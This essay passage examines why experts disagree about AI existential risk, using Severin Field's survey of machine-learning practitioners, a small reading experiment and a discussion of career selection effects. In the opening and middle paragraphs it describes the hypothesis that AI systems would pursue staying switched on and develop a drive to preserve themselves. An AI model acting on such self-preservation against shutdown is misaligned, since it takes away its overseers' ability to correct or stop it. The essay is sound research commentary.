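Under a deficit model, many experts would be calm about AI risk because they have never studied AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

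People who knew the idea less well were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The contrast was sharper when Field asked whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of the people who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

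Experts' answers tended to fall into two groups. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and that people could switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with its premises.

Field also tested this directly by giving participants one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings did not clearly change them more than the article did. That counts slightly against the deficit model, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading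 also gives people much less knowledge than an expert has.

Some sceptics gave reasons that more reading might not change. One objected that the text they had read extrapolated "naively from a graph". The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts, so each side could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

### Selection, and what is left for motive

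The link between knowing about AI safety and fearing AI could also come from career choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new machine learning graduates think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Half of those 100 go into safety research, and so do 2% of the other 900. The safety field then has 68 new members, of whom 50 (74%) expect a catastrophe, compared with about 5% of the 932 who went elsewhere. The safety researchers will soon know more about AI safety than the others, but the gap in belief existed before they learned any of it.

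This kind of selection almost certainly affects the surveys. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a fellowship for people who had already chosen to work on AI risk, and that fellowship also funded the study. Only about one in 10 of the people Field invited took part, as did about one in 13 of those O'Donovan invited, so experts with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented in both samples.

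Different starting assumptions have the best direct support as an explanation of why experts disagree, because the forecasters described them and they match the pattern of errors in two unrelated fields. But this explanation is less complete than it seems, because it leaves open why one intelligent person starts from the slow pace of history and another from the extinction of the mammoths. Temperament, training or social circle could all be responsible, and a motive could influence people's assumptions through any of them.

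Selection can also give people a motive to defend beliefs they formed without bias. A graduate who joins a safety organisation because the arguments seem sound will soon have colleagues who would be disappointed by a change of mind, and so will one who joins an AI company because the fears seem overblown. To separate selection from the effect of such motives, researchers would have to question students before they chose a career and again some years later. If future safety researchers and future developers already disagreed at the start and the gap stayed the same size, selection would explain it. If the gap grew, the researchers would still need to find out whether the two groups had seen different evidence or had judged the same evidence by different standards.
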